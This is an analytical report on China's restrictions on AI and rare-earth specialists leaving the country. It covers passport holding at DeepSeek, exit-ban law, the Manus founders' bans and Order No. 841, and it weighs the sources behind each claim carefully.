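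Suppose a start-up founder in Hangzhou is invited to speak in California, and a local official advises her not to go. No law stops her, but she would have to report her plans, so the official would know she had ignored the advice. A few months later she might need the same local government to support a loan application or buy her product, and she cannot tell whether the trip would count against her. One speech matters much less than the company's future, so she has good reason to stay home even if nobody has threatened her.

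Beijing had already given DeepSeek another informal instruction, not to engage with the media without approval, according to a person familiar with official thinking cited in Dawn's article. This suggests that officials expected a private company to follow instructions that had no published legal basis. It is weaker evidence that the company obeyed, because Liang had stopped speaking to the media months before DeepSeek became famous.

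Liang could resist pressure more easily than most start-up founders because he depended less on new loans or investors. A source close to DeepSeek told The Star that the company was in no hurry to raise money or start new commercial activities, and Liang was already a billionaire through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. But the fund and DeepSeek both operated in China, so he still had a lot to lose from a dispute with the authorities.

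The advice also allowed for necessary trips, and a founder with a major foreign customer might reasonably have decided to go. The accounts mention two trips that did not take place, and only one is clearly linked to official instructions. They give no figures for how many executives travelled anyway.

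## Passport holding and travel reports at private firms

Founders advised to avoid the United States kept their passports, but some less prominent staff at DeepSeek reportedly had to hand theirs over at about the same time. DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a private AI firm holding employees' passports, though almost everything known about the case comes from one article.

### The passports at DeepSeek

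In March 2025, the American technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek executives had in recent weeks barred some employees who develop AI models from traveling abroad freely. Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu attributed this to three people familiar with the company in their article, *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*.

Firstpost quotes The Information as reporting that DeepSeek had "taken the passports of some key employees". The Indian broadcaster NDTV also passed on the claim, saying that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports, especially those of research and development staff, so that employees could not leave China without approval. Holding passports was therefore a way to enforce a prior-approval rule, as it is in state-owned firms.

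The usual explanation for the measure comes from a post by Kylie Robison, a reporter at the technology site The Verge. She wrote that it was meant to protect confidential information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". NDTV says Robison cited three unnamed sources, but these are probably the same three people cited by The Information, because the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua says she was citing that outlet. Her post is therefore probably not independent confirmation. None of the accounts says that officials had classified any of DeepSeek's work, which they would have to do before the secrecy law could restrict an engineer's travel.

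Nobody has established how many employees had to hand over their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* put DeepSeek's workforce at about 130 and High-Flyer's at about 200. In a company that small, "some" employees could mean a handful of senior researchers or most of the people who build the models. The accounts also omit who approved trips, how often they refused, and whether High-Flyer still held the passports when Bloomberg published its story in May 2026.

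### Company rule or government order

The available accounts disagree about who imposed the restrictions. The Information attributed the travel restriction to company executives. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opens by saying that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, but two paragraphs later says that High-Flyer did. The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether the restrictions came from the company or the authorities.

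DeepSeek had its own reasons to restrict travel. It was working on a successor to R1 with a small staff, and its researchers had suddenly become famous. A company in that position might worry that an engineer would reveal too much at a foreign conference or accept a job offer there, even if no official had raised the subject.

But officials were taking a close interest in the company. In the same weeks, they were warning AI leaders about travel to the United States, and they had reportedly told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. They could easily have suggested that it keep its engineers in China too. Or executives might have guessed what officials wanted and acted before anyone asked. All three explanations fit the evidence, so the safest conclusion is that the company imposed the restriction and the government's part in it is unknown.

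Some later articles make the government's role look more certain than it was. NDTV and Firstpost both write that Xi Jinping's administration had labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure". The Information wrote that DeepSeek's fame had earned it a status "akin to national treasure", which sounds like the reporters' description of the company's standing. The later articles probably misread that phrase as an official label.

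### When the passport holding began

Some accounts date these events much too late. *China Locks Down AI Talent*, a guide for business users that AI Tool Briefing published in May 2026, says Bloomberg traced the practice to December 2025, when High-Flyer informally held the passports of some DeepSeek executives. Bloomberg's May article mentions neither High-Flyer nor December. The guide later attributes the date to a different source, the Indian site Greatandhra's summary of "earlier coverage".

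Singh (2025) covered the restrictions in *DeepSeek's "National Treasure" Status Leads to Travel Restrictions for Top Engineers* on 17 March 2025, nine months before December, and The Asia Business Daily followed on 22 March. Since The Information described events of "recent weeks", the restrictions probably began in February or early March. The March articles also rule out The Next Web's claim that the controls began in 2026. High-Flyer could have collected more passports in December, but AI Tool Briefing cites no original report that it did.

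The error changes how the 2026 curbs seem to have developed. High-Flyer began holding passports more than a year before Bloomberg's report, as part of the reaction to R1. A December start would make the practice look like a trial run for a government rule that followed within months. AI Tool Briefing also says the arrangement "hardened" into the 2026 policy, but Bloomberg reported no such link.

### Investors and recruiters

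The Information also reported that the government of Zhejiang province, where High-Flyer has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Its sources for this were two people, neither of them among the three who described the travel restriction.

DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time. The Information had reported on 19 February 2025 that the company was considering outside funding for the first time, having avoided it partly so that investors could not press it to commercialise its products too quickly. Officials were therefore screening potential investors, who would expect to hear about the company's plans before buying a stake. According to The Information, DeepSeek had only recently started its first fundraising when Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, held talks about investing in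 April 2026.

NDTV describes the screening as a direct government role in deciding who could invest, while The Information says only that officials controlled access to meetings. Controls closer to NDTV's description came later. The Next Web reports that in late April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, and other agencies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American capital unless they had clearance.

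The evidence of pressure on recruiters is much weaker. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian site, reports that the Zhejiang authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, but it names no original source, so on this evidence the claim is only a rumour. It is plausible, because holding passports does not stop an engineer from joining a rival in Beijing or Shanghai. If true, it would suggest that provincial officials wanted to keep DeepSeek's team together as well as in China.

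### The duty to report trips

In 2025, DeepSeek's engineers reportedly needed permission to travel. The travel reports described in Bloomberg's May 2026 article, republished by ThePrint, were a lighter requirement. Bloomberg did not say which office received the reports, which firms' staff had to file them, or when the requirement began.

An invented example shows how much the 2026 approval rule changes. Chen Wei, an engineer at a private AI company in Beijing, wants to attend a conference in Singapore in three weeks. Under a duty to report, he tells the authorities his dates and destination and then goes. An official who objects has to contact him and talk him out of it, and he can still travel if nobody reads his report.

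Under the approval rule, the same trip cannot go ahead until someone approves it. If nobody reads Chen's request, he misses the conference, so the authorities can stop him without refusing or giving a reason. The official who approves the trip also takes some responsibility for it. If Chen then accepts a job in Singapore, a superior may ask who let him go. An official who only received his travel report would be much safer, and so would have less reason to object to the trip.

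Travel reports can still be useful to the authorities, because over several years they would show which engineers travel often, where they go and which conferences they attend. Agencies could have used this information to judge who was important enough to the country to go on the 2026 list, although Bloomberg did not report what evidence they used.

Bloomberg also made a weaker claim than some summaries suggest. It said that approval "hasn't necessarily been a requirement", so some engineers may already have needed it. The secret-related staff of the chip company that Sing Tao described did, and DeepSeek's researchers may have too. For them, the main change in 2026 may have been who gave permission. Previously, DeepSeek or its parent apparently decided whether its researchers could travel, while Bloomberg's sources referred to approval from the "relevant authorities".

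### The lists of rare-earth specialists

In mid-2025 the authorities reportedly singled out specialists in rare earths for what they knew, much as they later did with AI staff. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and fighter jets. China makes over 90 per cent of the world's processed rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

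In the weeks before the Wall Street Journal first reported this on 25 June 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce asked rare-earth companies in the country for lists of their technical specialists, according to TheFly's *China asks rare-earth companies for information on experts, WSJ reports*. The lists were to include each person's expertise, education, research background and personal information. The ministry wanted to build a formal catalogue of Chinese nationals with rare-earth expertise and keep track of them, so that they would not travel abroad and reveal secrets.

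The request covered workers who process rare earths as well as those who make them into magnets, according to TrendForce's *China's New Rare Earth Rules Reportedly Target Experts, Curb Overseas Travel*.

There was less evidence for the passport reports than for the lists. According to Newser's *China Tightens Grip on Its Rare-Earth Secrets* (2025), only one of the Journal's sources said that some experts had to hand in their passports. TrendForce reported this as a general requirement for firms to collect passports, and The Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls* repeated the claim without mentioning that it came from one person.

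A year later, Jackson, Scheyder and colleagues at Reuters spoke to three people who said that some rare-earth technicians had been ordered to surrender their passports. The report, which Aaj News also carried as *A bachelor's in rare earths?* (2026), was mainly about how China trains these specialists.

| | Wall Street Journal, June 2025 | Reuters, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources on passports | One person | Three people |
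| Who gave them up | Some experts | Some technicians |
| Who received them | Employers or local authorities | A government body the sources did not identify |
| Timing | Lists requested in "recent weeks" | Controls tightened after the American tariffs of April 2025 |

The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, but the finding is still better supported than the accounts of the DeepSeek case, which all originate with The Information. Neither the National Development and Reform Commission nor the industry ministry answered Reuters' questions about the crackdown.

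The tariffs help explain the timing. In April 2025, as the trade dispute with the United States worsened, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets. This gave foreign buyers a strong reason to develop their own supply, and they needed people who knew how to refine the metals.

Refining rare earths is difficult because the 17 elements have nearly identical chemical properties. To extract the neodymium and praseodymium used in electric cars, for example, a refinery must first remove the more common lanthanum and cerium with a complicated mixture of acids and bases. Constantine Karayannopoulos, who used to run two rare-earth companies, told Reuters that graduates he hired in China were productive immediately, while those he hired elsewhere needed three years of training. Lynas, an Australian company and the largest producer outside China, used Chinese consultants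 before it developed its own expertise. Consultants who travel abroad can therefore partly undermine export licensing.

China later tried to control this kind of transfer directly. Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* describes a rule of 9 October 2025 that required a licence to pass mining, smelting, separation or magnet-making technology to any foreign person or organisation, inside or outside China. The rule also covered services such as equipment maintenance and upgrades. An engineer could therefore need a licence to explain a separation process to a foreign company. Three weeks later, according to China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*, China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year as part of a deal with the United States.

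Such a rule is much harder to enforce on conversations than on shipments, because customs officers can inspect a crate of magnets but cannot check what a technician says at a meeting in Perth. Holding the technician's passport prevents the meeting, but it also stops family visits and holidays abroad.

The rare-earth case, which Bloomberg did not mention, is a closer precedent for the AI curbs than the state-firm executives it did mention. China's commerce ministry asked the whole rare-earth industry for the names of people chosen for their expertise, whatever their rank, to put in a central catalogue. Some Zhejiang universities had registered staff for their expertise years earlier, but only from among their own employees.

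The methods may still have differed, since the ministry relied on companies to identify their specialists, while Bloomberg's sources said the authorities assessed individual AI staff themselves. It is also unclear how far the rare-earth controls extended to private firms. The refiners that Reuters describes in Baotou, the industry's main centre, are state-owned, and neither report says who owned the firms whose staff gave up their passports. Some of these cases may have been state-owned firms extending their usual custody of managers' passports to technicians.

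### Whether a private employer may keep a passport

None of the accounts of DeepSeek cites a law or contract that allowed High-Flyer to keep its engineers' passports, and Chinese law gives a private employer no obvious power to do so. Article 2 of the Passport Law forbids any organisation or individual to detain a passport unlawfully, and Article 15 allows only state bodies to seize one.

Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law bars employers from withholding the identity cards or other documents of workers they hire. Under Article 84, the labour authorities must order an employer that does so to return the documents, and other laws may add a penalty.

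A company could reply that its staff handed over their passports voluntarily. The law forbids withholding a document, and an engineer who can get a passport back from the company safe on request has arguably lost nothing. This defence is much weaker if the company refuses to return the passport. Consent is also doubtful when employees fear that refusing will end their careers.

Secrecy law does not clearly allow a private company to hold employees' passports either. Even for an engineer in a secret-related post, its articles on travel cover permission to leave the country, not who keeps the passport. State employers can rely on separate rules for registering state personnel, but those rules were not written for private companies.

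If the information is only a trade secret, the company can, like any employer, require confidentiality, decide whom to send to a conference, and refuse leave at a busy time. It might also require employees, in their contracts, to ask before travelling abroad, and discipline anyone who doesn't. None of this would entitle the company to keep the passport of an employee who wanted it back.

The exit and entry regulation of September 2026 does not appear to fill the gap either. 宋 and 管 (2026) write in *841 号令深度解读*, the Chinese version of the Han Kun lawyers' analysis, that the regulation creates no general requirement for approval to leave China. They describe its main subjects as the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners, and the regulation of intermediaries. In any case, the regulation took effect about a year and a half after High-Flyer reportedly collected the passports.

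A government order would not necessarily have strengthened High-Flyer's legal position. Article 15 lets state bodies seize passports only from parties to a case, and nobody has reported a case against DeepSeek's engineers. Officials who wanted to keep the engineers in China without opening a case would therefore have had a reason to leave the matter to the company. This is a guess about motive, but it would explain why it is so hard to tell a company rule from a government order.

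An engineer who wanted her passport back would have few good options. She could complain to the local labour authorities, and she would have a strong legal case. But if the company had acted at the request of local officials, she would be asking one part of the local government to overrule another. She could report the passport lost and apply for a new one, but she would have to lie to the police. This might work, because there is no evidence that private AI staff are on the police registration list. Or she could resign. A private company would then have even less reason to keep the passport, though the bank saleswoman in Nanjing waited six months for hers.

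## Exit bans enforced at the border

Border inspection officers enforce exit bans, so an engineer who has a passport may still be unable to leave. Published national law provides for these bans, so the evidence for them is much stronger than for the passport holding at DeepSeek. But some of the legal grounds are very broad, and many people learn of a ban only when they try to leave.

### The grounds in Article 12

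Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lists six circumstances in which a Chinese citizen may not leave the country. China Daily's website carries the law in English.

Four of the grounds for an exit ban are fairly specific. They cover people involved in criminal cases, people involved in pending civil cases, people without a valid travel document, and people who have to stay for a set period, either after a criminal penalty for a border offence or after another country has sent them back for illegal exit, residence or work.

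Even on these grounds, people can be stopped unexpectedly. Lili Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, notes that Chinese law has no clear standard of evidence for naming someone a criminal suspect, which gives the police a lot of discretion. In civil cases, courts can impose a ban before they rule on the dispute, and sometimes on people who are not parties to it. In 2019 a Shanghai court stopped Richard O'Halloran, an Irish director of an aircraft leasing firm, from leaving because of a case involving his employer. A separate article of the law covers foreigners, but its wording on civil cases is the same.

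The other two grounds are open-ended. Under item 5, a citizen may not leave if the "relevant competent department" of the State Council decides that national security or interests may suffer, even if the citizen has broken no law. Song found no authoritative definition of which departments count, what "national security or interest" means, or what it takes to endanger either. The authorities have used this item against dissidents, human rights lawyers and their families, and independent economists and academics. In 2018, for example, they cited national security when they stopped an economist at the Unirule think tank from going to an event at Harvard.

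Item 6 covers any other circumstances set out in laws and administrative regulations. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, so it can add grounds for an exit ban without new legislation. It did so in July 2026 with Order No. 841.

Some legal scholars doubt that lower-level rules can add grounds for exit bans. China's Legislation Law allows only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee to restrict personal liberty, and Song agrees with the scholar Chen Qing'an that an exit ban is arguably such a restriction. The government could reply that the legislature itself allowed for further grounds in item 6.

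Song puts the number of laws that allow exit bans at 178, while Laura Harth of the rights group Safeguard Defenders, quoted by Pomfret and Woo in a 2023 Reuters article, counted 15. The figures probably differ because Song counts regulations and local rules as laws, as well as national statutes.

The amended counter-espionage law, in force since 1 July 2023, was the fifteenth law on Harth's count. According to Safeguard Defenders, it allows exit bans on anyone suspected of espionage, and on Chinese citizens who the authorities believe may harm national security after they leave. The second ground, like item 5, depends on a prediction.

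### From the decision to the airport

Courts, prosecutors, the police, state security organs, anti-corruption investigators and many government departments have the power to order exit bans, or have done so in practice. Only a department of the State Council can order a ban under item 5.

The deciding body then notifies the border inspection authorities, who enter the person's name and details in their database. Australia's foreign ministry, cited by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, reports that tax, customs and law enforcement departments contribute data to the biometric databases that support border checks. The ministry could not establish how the exit control list works.

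At the airport, an officer checks the traveller's passport and refuses departure if the name is on the exit-ban list. Arguing at the desk is unlikely to help, because the officer is carrying out another body's decision and may know little about the reasons for it.

Under a 1987 notice, the authorities were to inform people of a ban as early as possible, rather than wait until they reached the border. But Song found that most people under a ban didn't know about it until an officer stopped them. At Shanghai's Pudong airport alone, thousands of travellers learned of their bans just before boarding, according to Chen.

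The body that decided on an exit ban must cancel it when the grounds for it no longer exist. If officials are slow to cancel it, the ban can remain in force without grounds, and a person who was never told about it cannot remind them.

### Numbers, duration and appeal

In the three years before March 2019, courts imposed exit bans on 34,000 people who had failed to obey court orders, mostly orders to repay debts. This is the firmest figure available, but it leaves out bans by the police and government departments. Safeguard Defenders estimates that "tens of thousands" of Chinese people are under exit bans, according to SBS's *China is preventing tens of thousands of people from leaving the country*. The figures are compatible and suggest that the typical ban has more to do with unpaid debt than with technology.

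Pomfret and Woo also found an apparent surge in court cases that mention exit bans. But court records are a poor guide to national security bans, because a ministry can impose one without going to a judge. A Safeguard Defenders campaign director told the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada that a "severe lack of transparency" makes the overall scale hard to measure.

The length of a ban depends on who imposes it. Courts usually start with three months and can extend the ban repeatedly. The police follow internal rules, which Chen says normally set a term of one year and allow up to five in exceptional cases. Daniel Hsu, an American citizen, could not leave China from 2017 until November 2021.

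A person banned from leaving by a court under the Civil Procedure Law can appeal to a higher court or ask the same court to reconsider. For bans under the Exit and Entry Administration Law, lawyers reported no clear procedure for challenging them. A ban by a government department is an administrative decision, so in theory the person can ask for an official review or sue. But some people could not sue because they could not find out which authority had banned them.

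Another difficulty is that a person can challenge a passport refusal and lose without any judge examining the suspicion behind it. Shanghai's exit-entry office refused Zhao Qinjun a new passport because the police had named him as a suspect in a contract fraud and put him on an internal list of people who may not leave the country. Zhao said nobody had charged him or told him that he was a suspect. The court ruled that the office had followed the Passport Law and that whether he belonged on the list was a question for a different case.

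### The Manus founders

The best-known exit bans in China's AI industry are those on two founders of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. The Beijing company Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025. The agent quickly became popular in China and Silicon Valley and attracted money from the American fund Benchmark.

In July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, and its team left China. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, and Manus was to close its remaining operations in China. Chinese authorities soon said they would review the deal, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune.

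In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore. Officials asked them about possible breaches of foreign direct investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. The Financial Times reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

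The founders could still travel within China, and Manus began looking for law firms and consultancies to help. Reuters adds in *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report, and that the Ministry of Public Security did not immediately respond to questions.

On 27 April, the commission's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. The company took several months to comply. Tencent and other investors raised money to buy the shares back from Meta, and in August Manus said it would operate independently again, as reported in CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

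The bans ended around the same time as the deal. On 17 August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift them now that the company had cancelled the sale. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for the launch of Manus 2.0, so his ban lasted about six months at most. On 8 October, the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter, who confirmed that both men were free to travel. The same day, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

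None of these accounts cites the legal ground for the bans. Nobody reported that the founders were suspects in a criminal case or parties to a civil one. Item 5 of Article 12 is the best fit, since the commission is a department of the State Council and Beijing treated the deal as a security matter. Officials kept the founders in China until the sale was called off, which suggests that the bans also served to pressure the company. But officials may just have wanted both men available during the review and the unwinding. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving when they may be subject to an investigation.

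Bloomberg's sources for the May report on AI staff did not necessarily link the approval rule to Manus. According to Ukrainian extracts from Bloomberg's September report, the rule dates from the start of 2026. If so, it came after Meta announced it was buying Manus but before the founders were banned from leaving China in March. Officials could have been reacting to the sale, to earlier worries about losing technology, or to both.

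### The June 2026 rules on sending technical staff abroad

On 1 June 2026, five weeks after the order against Meta, the State Council issued a regulation on outbound investment that covers the kind of move Manus had made. It took effect on 1 July. *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the main provisions.

Article 13 forbids investors to transfer technology abroad if Chinese law prohibits its export or if they lack a required export licence. It also forbids them to get around this by relocating technical staff, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training overseas. Some investors had treated these methods as a legal grey area. "Investors" includes individuals in China, so a start-up founder can breach the rule personally. Under Article 28, the authorities can order the parties to sell an investment even after a deal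 has closed.

The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes this as a ban on moving talent in sensitive sectors abroad without approval. It links the ban to "Singapore-washing", the practice of moving a Chinese company to Singapore to distance it from China. But the passage it quotes from the regulation only bars investors from transferring technology that is "prohibited from export" by sending technical personnel across borders. Moving engineers to Singapore would therefore break the rule only if they took such technology with them, though this is hard to rule out when the knowledge is in their heads.

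The regulation applies to investments, not to travel in general, and does not require an engineer to ask permission for a holiday or a conference. Manus had moved its team almost a year before the regulation took effect.

### Order No. 841

Order No. 841 links breaches of technology rules to exit bans. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation, the government announced it on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lists three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving the country (State Council, 2026).

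| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once an embassy or other body has verified the facts | 6 months to 3 years from the return to China |
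| Breach of export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not specified |

Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that the technology ground has no time limit. Officials could set a term in each case, or keep a ban in place for as long as they see a risk. The duty to cancel a ban when its grounds no longer exist offers some protection. An engineer could argue, for example, that a training method from two years ago no longer matters because competitors have found better ones. But the department that imposed the ban would decide whether to accept that argument, at least at first.

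This ground and the outbound investment rules may apply together. *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), by the law firm CMS, concludes that they give the authorities an express legal basis for restricting travel in technology export cases. A founder who moved a team abroad in breach of Article 13 might have to sell the foreign company and then be unable to leave China.

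Article 6 requires the body that imposes an exit ban to give the person the facts, reasons, legal basis and means of appeal in writing. This applies to all lawful exit bans, not only those under Article 4, and would help people who previously could not find out who had banned them.

However, officials need not inform the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Bans under item 5 of Article 12 are by definition about national security, so this exception could easily cover many of them. It could also cover the technology ground if officials treat technological security as part of national security. At the airport, border officers tell the person only what the deciding body's notice allows.

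Song and Guan, the Han Kun lawyers, say that the authorities must give notice before they impose a restriction, but the regulation sets no deadline for notice and does not say that it must come first. The authorities largely ignored the 1987 instruction to inform people early, so Article 6 may not change what happens at airports.

### An engineer who has broken no rule

Lin Hao is a hypothetical employee who trains models at a private AI company in Hangzhou. Government agencies have told him he needs approval for every foreign trip. He holds no state secrets and has never broken an export rule. In October 2026 he books a week's holiday in Tokyo without seeking approval.

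Article 4 does not cover Lin. He has not been detained for a border offence or done anything unlawful abroad. The technology ground applies only to someone who has broken a rule. Officials have to show only that the breach "may" endanger security, but a fear that Lin will talk in Tokyo about his work is not a breach. Song and Guan read the provision the same way and conclude that a person's occupation or employer is not enough for a ban.

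An official would have a weak argument that Lin broke one of the "other" rules in Article 4 by ignoring the approval requirement. The rules that the article names concern exports and technology trade, and nobody has published the requirement.

The commerce ministry could, however, ban Lin from leaving if he had sent the training code for an unreleased model to a company in Singapore without a required export licence. He might even break the rules on his holiday by discussing controlled technology or carrying it on his laptop, which Song and Guan advise companies to consider as possible transfers. A ban could then prevent his next trip, though officials would first have to find out what he had shared.

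Article 3 of the order requires travellers to give true reasons for their trips. Immigration authorities can check these reasons, ask for documents or electronic data, and stop a person from leaving for making a false statement. If Lin told an officer he was going on holiday when he was going to a job interview, the officer could stop him for the lie, even though travelling without approval would not itself be a ground for stopping him.

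Item 5 of Article 12 is a greater risk to him because it requires no breach. A State Council department could decide that his departure might harm national interests. Song and Guan's point about occupation would offer him little protection because they were interpreting the technology ground in Article 4, which leaves the older and broader power in place.

### What legal basis the May approvals could have

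Both 2026 regulations took effect after Bloomberg reported the approval rule in May, so neither can be its original basis. They also do not provide a clear basis for it now, because they do not require anyone to seek approval before each trip. The secrecy law does require this, but only for people in secret-related posts.

Item 5 was available in May, and a ministry could in theory have used it to ban every AI specialist on the list from leaving, then lifted each ban for an approved trip. The approval rule would then have worked exactly like an exit ban at the airport. But each ban would have required a decision that the person's departure could harm national security or interests, and Bloomberg's sources described no such decisions.

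The agencies more likely relied on informal authority, backed by the possibility of a ban under item 5. An official who can ask a ministry to ban an engineer from leaving does not need a published rule to make the engineer ask for permission. This is an inference, but it fits what happened in March 2025, when officials gave AI founders advice that also had no published legal basis.

Bloomberg's reports do not describe any specialist on the list who tried to leave China with a valid passport but no approval. Such an attempt would be the clearest test, because if border officers stopped the person, it would suggest that the agencies had already turned the list into a set of exit bans.

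### Official aims, criticism and reported use

The government presents Order No. 841 mainly as an administrative measure. According to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), it aims to standardise border procedures, protect travellers' rights and safeguard sovereignty, security and development interests. At a press briefing, officials named citizens' safety abroad, foreigners' entry and intermediaries as the three main subjects. The technology ground does not obviously fit any of them.

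Outside observers gave that reason more weight. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) linked the rules to growing concern about technology exports as China competes with the United States in AI. The consultancy Trivium saw them as another sign that China is serious about keeping key technical knowledge in the country.

The rules alarmed some people they were unlikely to affect. In *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article, Beijing resident Miles Zheng said he had felt no panic until warnings about 15 September filled his social media. The article also reported concern among foreign businesses. Press summaries may have added to the worry. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) opens by saying that the rules bar citizens who are a potential threat to technology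 security, and only later mentions that they target violations.

Critics of the order object to how much discretion it gives officials. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government body for China policy, said it would "legalize" border controls that previously had no legal basis. The order particularly concerns Taiwan because Beijing regards Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens and could apply Article 4 to them.

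Amnesty International criticised the vague references to national security and the exception to the duty to inform in a letter to the EU's foreign policy chief, *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026). It also described how, in June 2026, the authorities stopped the human rights lawyer Yu Wensheng from leaving the country with his wife and son, on the grounds that the family posed a threat to national security. This happened before Order No. 841 existed, so Amnesty's strongest example concerns the older powers. In the same month, the government had published a human rights plan that promised to prevent unlawful restrictions on the movement of relatives of people involved in crimes.

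None of the news reports and law firm briefings on Order No. 841 names a person banned under the technology ground. Most were published before or on the day the order took effect, so they could hardly have recorded a case. Later cases may also go unreported, because officials can withhold the reasons for a ban and engineers who hope to travel again have little to gain from talking to journalists. The authorities did not use the new ground to prolong the bans on the Manus founders, who were both free to travel within weeks of the order taking effect.

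## Evidence on what travel controls achieve and cost

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI knowledge China's travel controls keep in the country. Arguments about the controls rely instead on how knowledge spreads, data about where Chinese researchers study and work, and forecasts. Most of the data predate the 2026 curbs.

### The case for controlling people

Supporters of travel controls can point out that some of the most valuable knowledge in AI is in a few people's heads. A published paper describes the method that worked but usually leaves out the failed attempts, how the team cleaned its data, and the early signs that a training run is going wrong. An engineer who knows these things could save a competitor months of experiments.

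This knowledge can leave China when an engineer talks to people at a conference, takes a job with a foreign company, or moves abroad with a whole team, as Manus's staff did. As with rare earths, export rules that work on goods and files are hard to enforce on conversations. Officials will rarely find out what an engineer says abroad, but they can refuse permission for the trip without having to prove that anyone broke a rule.

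The knowledge may also be concentrated enough for such controls to be practical. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 223 authors on DeepSeek's first five papers, of whom only 31 worked on all five. The R1 paper listed 18 of its 194 contributors as core contributors. A government that wanted to protect DeepSeek's methods could therefore restrict only a few dozen people. Zegart and Johnston also argue that export controls and spending on computing power cannot protect America's lead by themselves, because talent matters too. Their argument is about American policy, but officials in Beijing could use it to justify keeping engineers at home.

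The older controls on state employees would not cover many of the AI staff. According to the Bloomberg extracts on InternetUA, much of China's AI elite emerged after the launch of ChatGPT, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups.

### What a travel control blocks

Even a strictly enforced travel control closes only some of the routes by which knowledge can spread.

| Route | Effect of a travel control |
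|---|---|
| Talking to foreign specialists abroad | Blocked if officials refuse the trip |
| Taking a job abroad | Move blocked, but the person could still work remotely |
| Moving a team abroad | Blocked for the people under control |
| Calls and messages | None |
| Papers and open model weights | None |
| Meeting foreigners in China | None |

The travel curbs work best against recruitment and relocation, because a foreign employer usually wants the person to move. They do much less to stop someone determined to sell a secret, who can do so from within China. But calls and messages leave records that an employer or the police might find, so a careful person might prefer to meet abroad. Refusing a conference trip also prevents the kind of accidental disclosure officials feared in 2025.

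DeepSeek kept publishing its research after it reportedly restricted its engineers' travel, so it evidently considered the two compatible. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update of the study adds two DeepSeek papers, on the V3.2 model in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026.

Open model weights spread even more easily. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) note in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many American start-ups build on Chinese open models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. These start-ups get the finished model without meeting anyone who made it, but not the training data or the experience needed to build the next model. A travel control can protect only this unreleased knowledge, and nobody has estimated how much it is worth.

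Competitors may be able to copy even closed models remotely. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says that China and the United States have accused each other of stealing the capabilities of locally developed technology. One way to do this is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another. It can collect those answers over the internet, without help from the engineers who built the original.

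The Next Web argues that the controls are easier to impose than to enforce as they cover more people. An official with a long list of people can't learn what each one works on, and so must either approve trips without knowing much about them or refuse many harmless ones.

### Where Chinese AI researchers study and work

The findings of two studies seem to conflict on whether Chinese researchers who go to the United States later return. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

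Zegart and Johnston found far more people who had gone back. Of the 201 DeepSeek authors for whom they had career data, 49 had worked or studied at an American institution, but only 15 still had an American affiliation in 2025. In the 2026 update, which covers 356 authors, 70.3 per cent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China.

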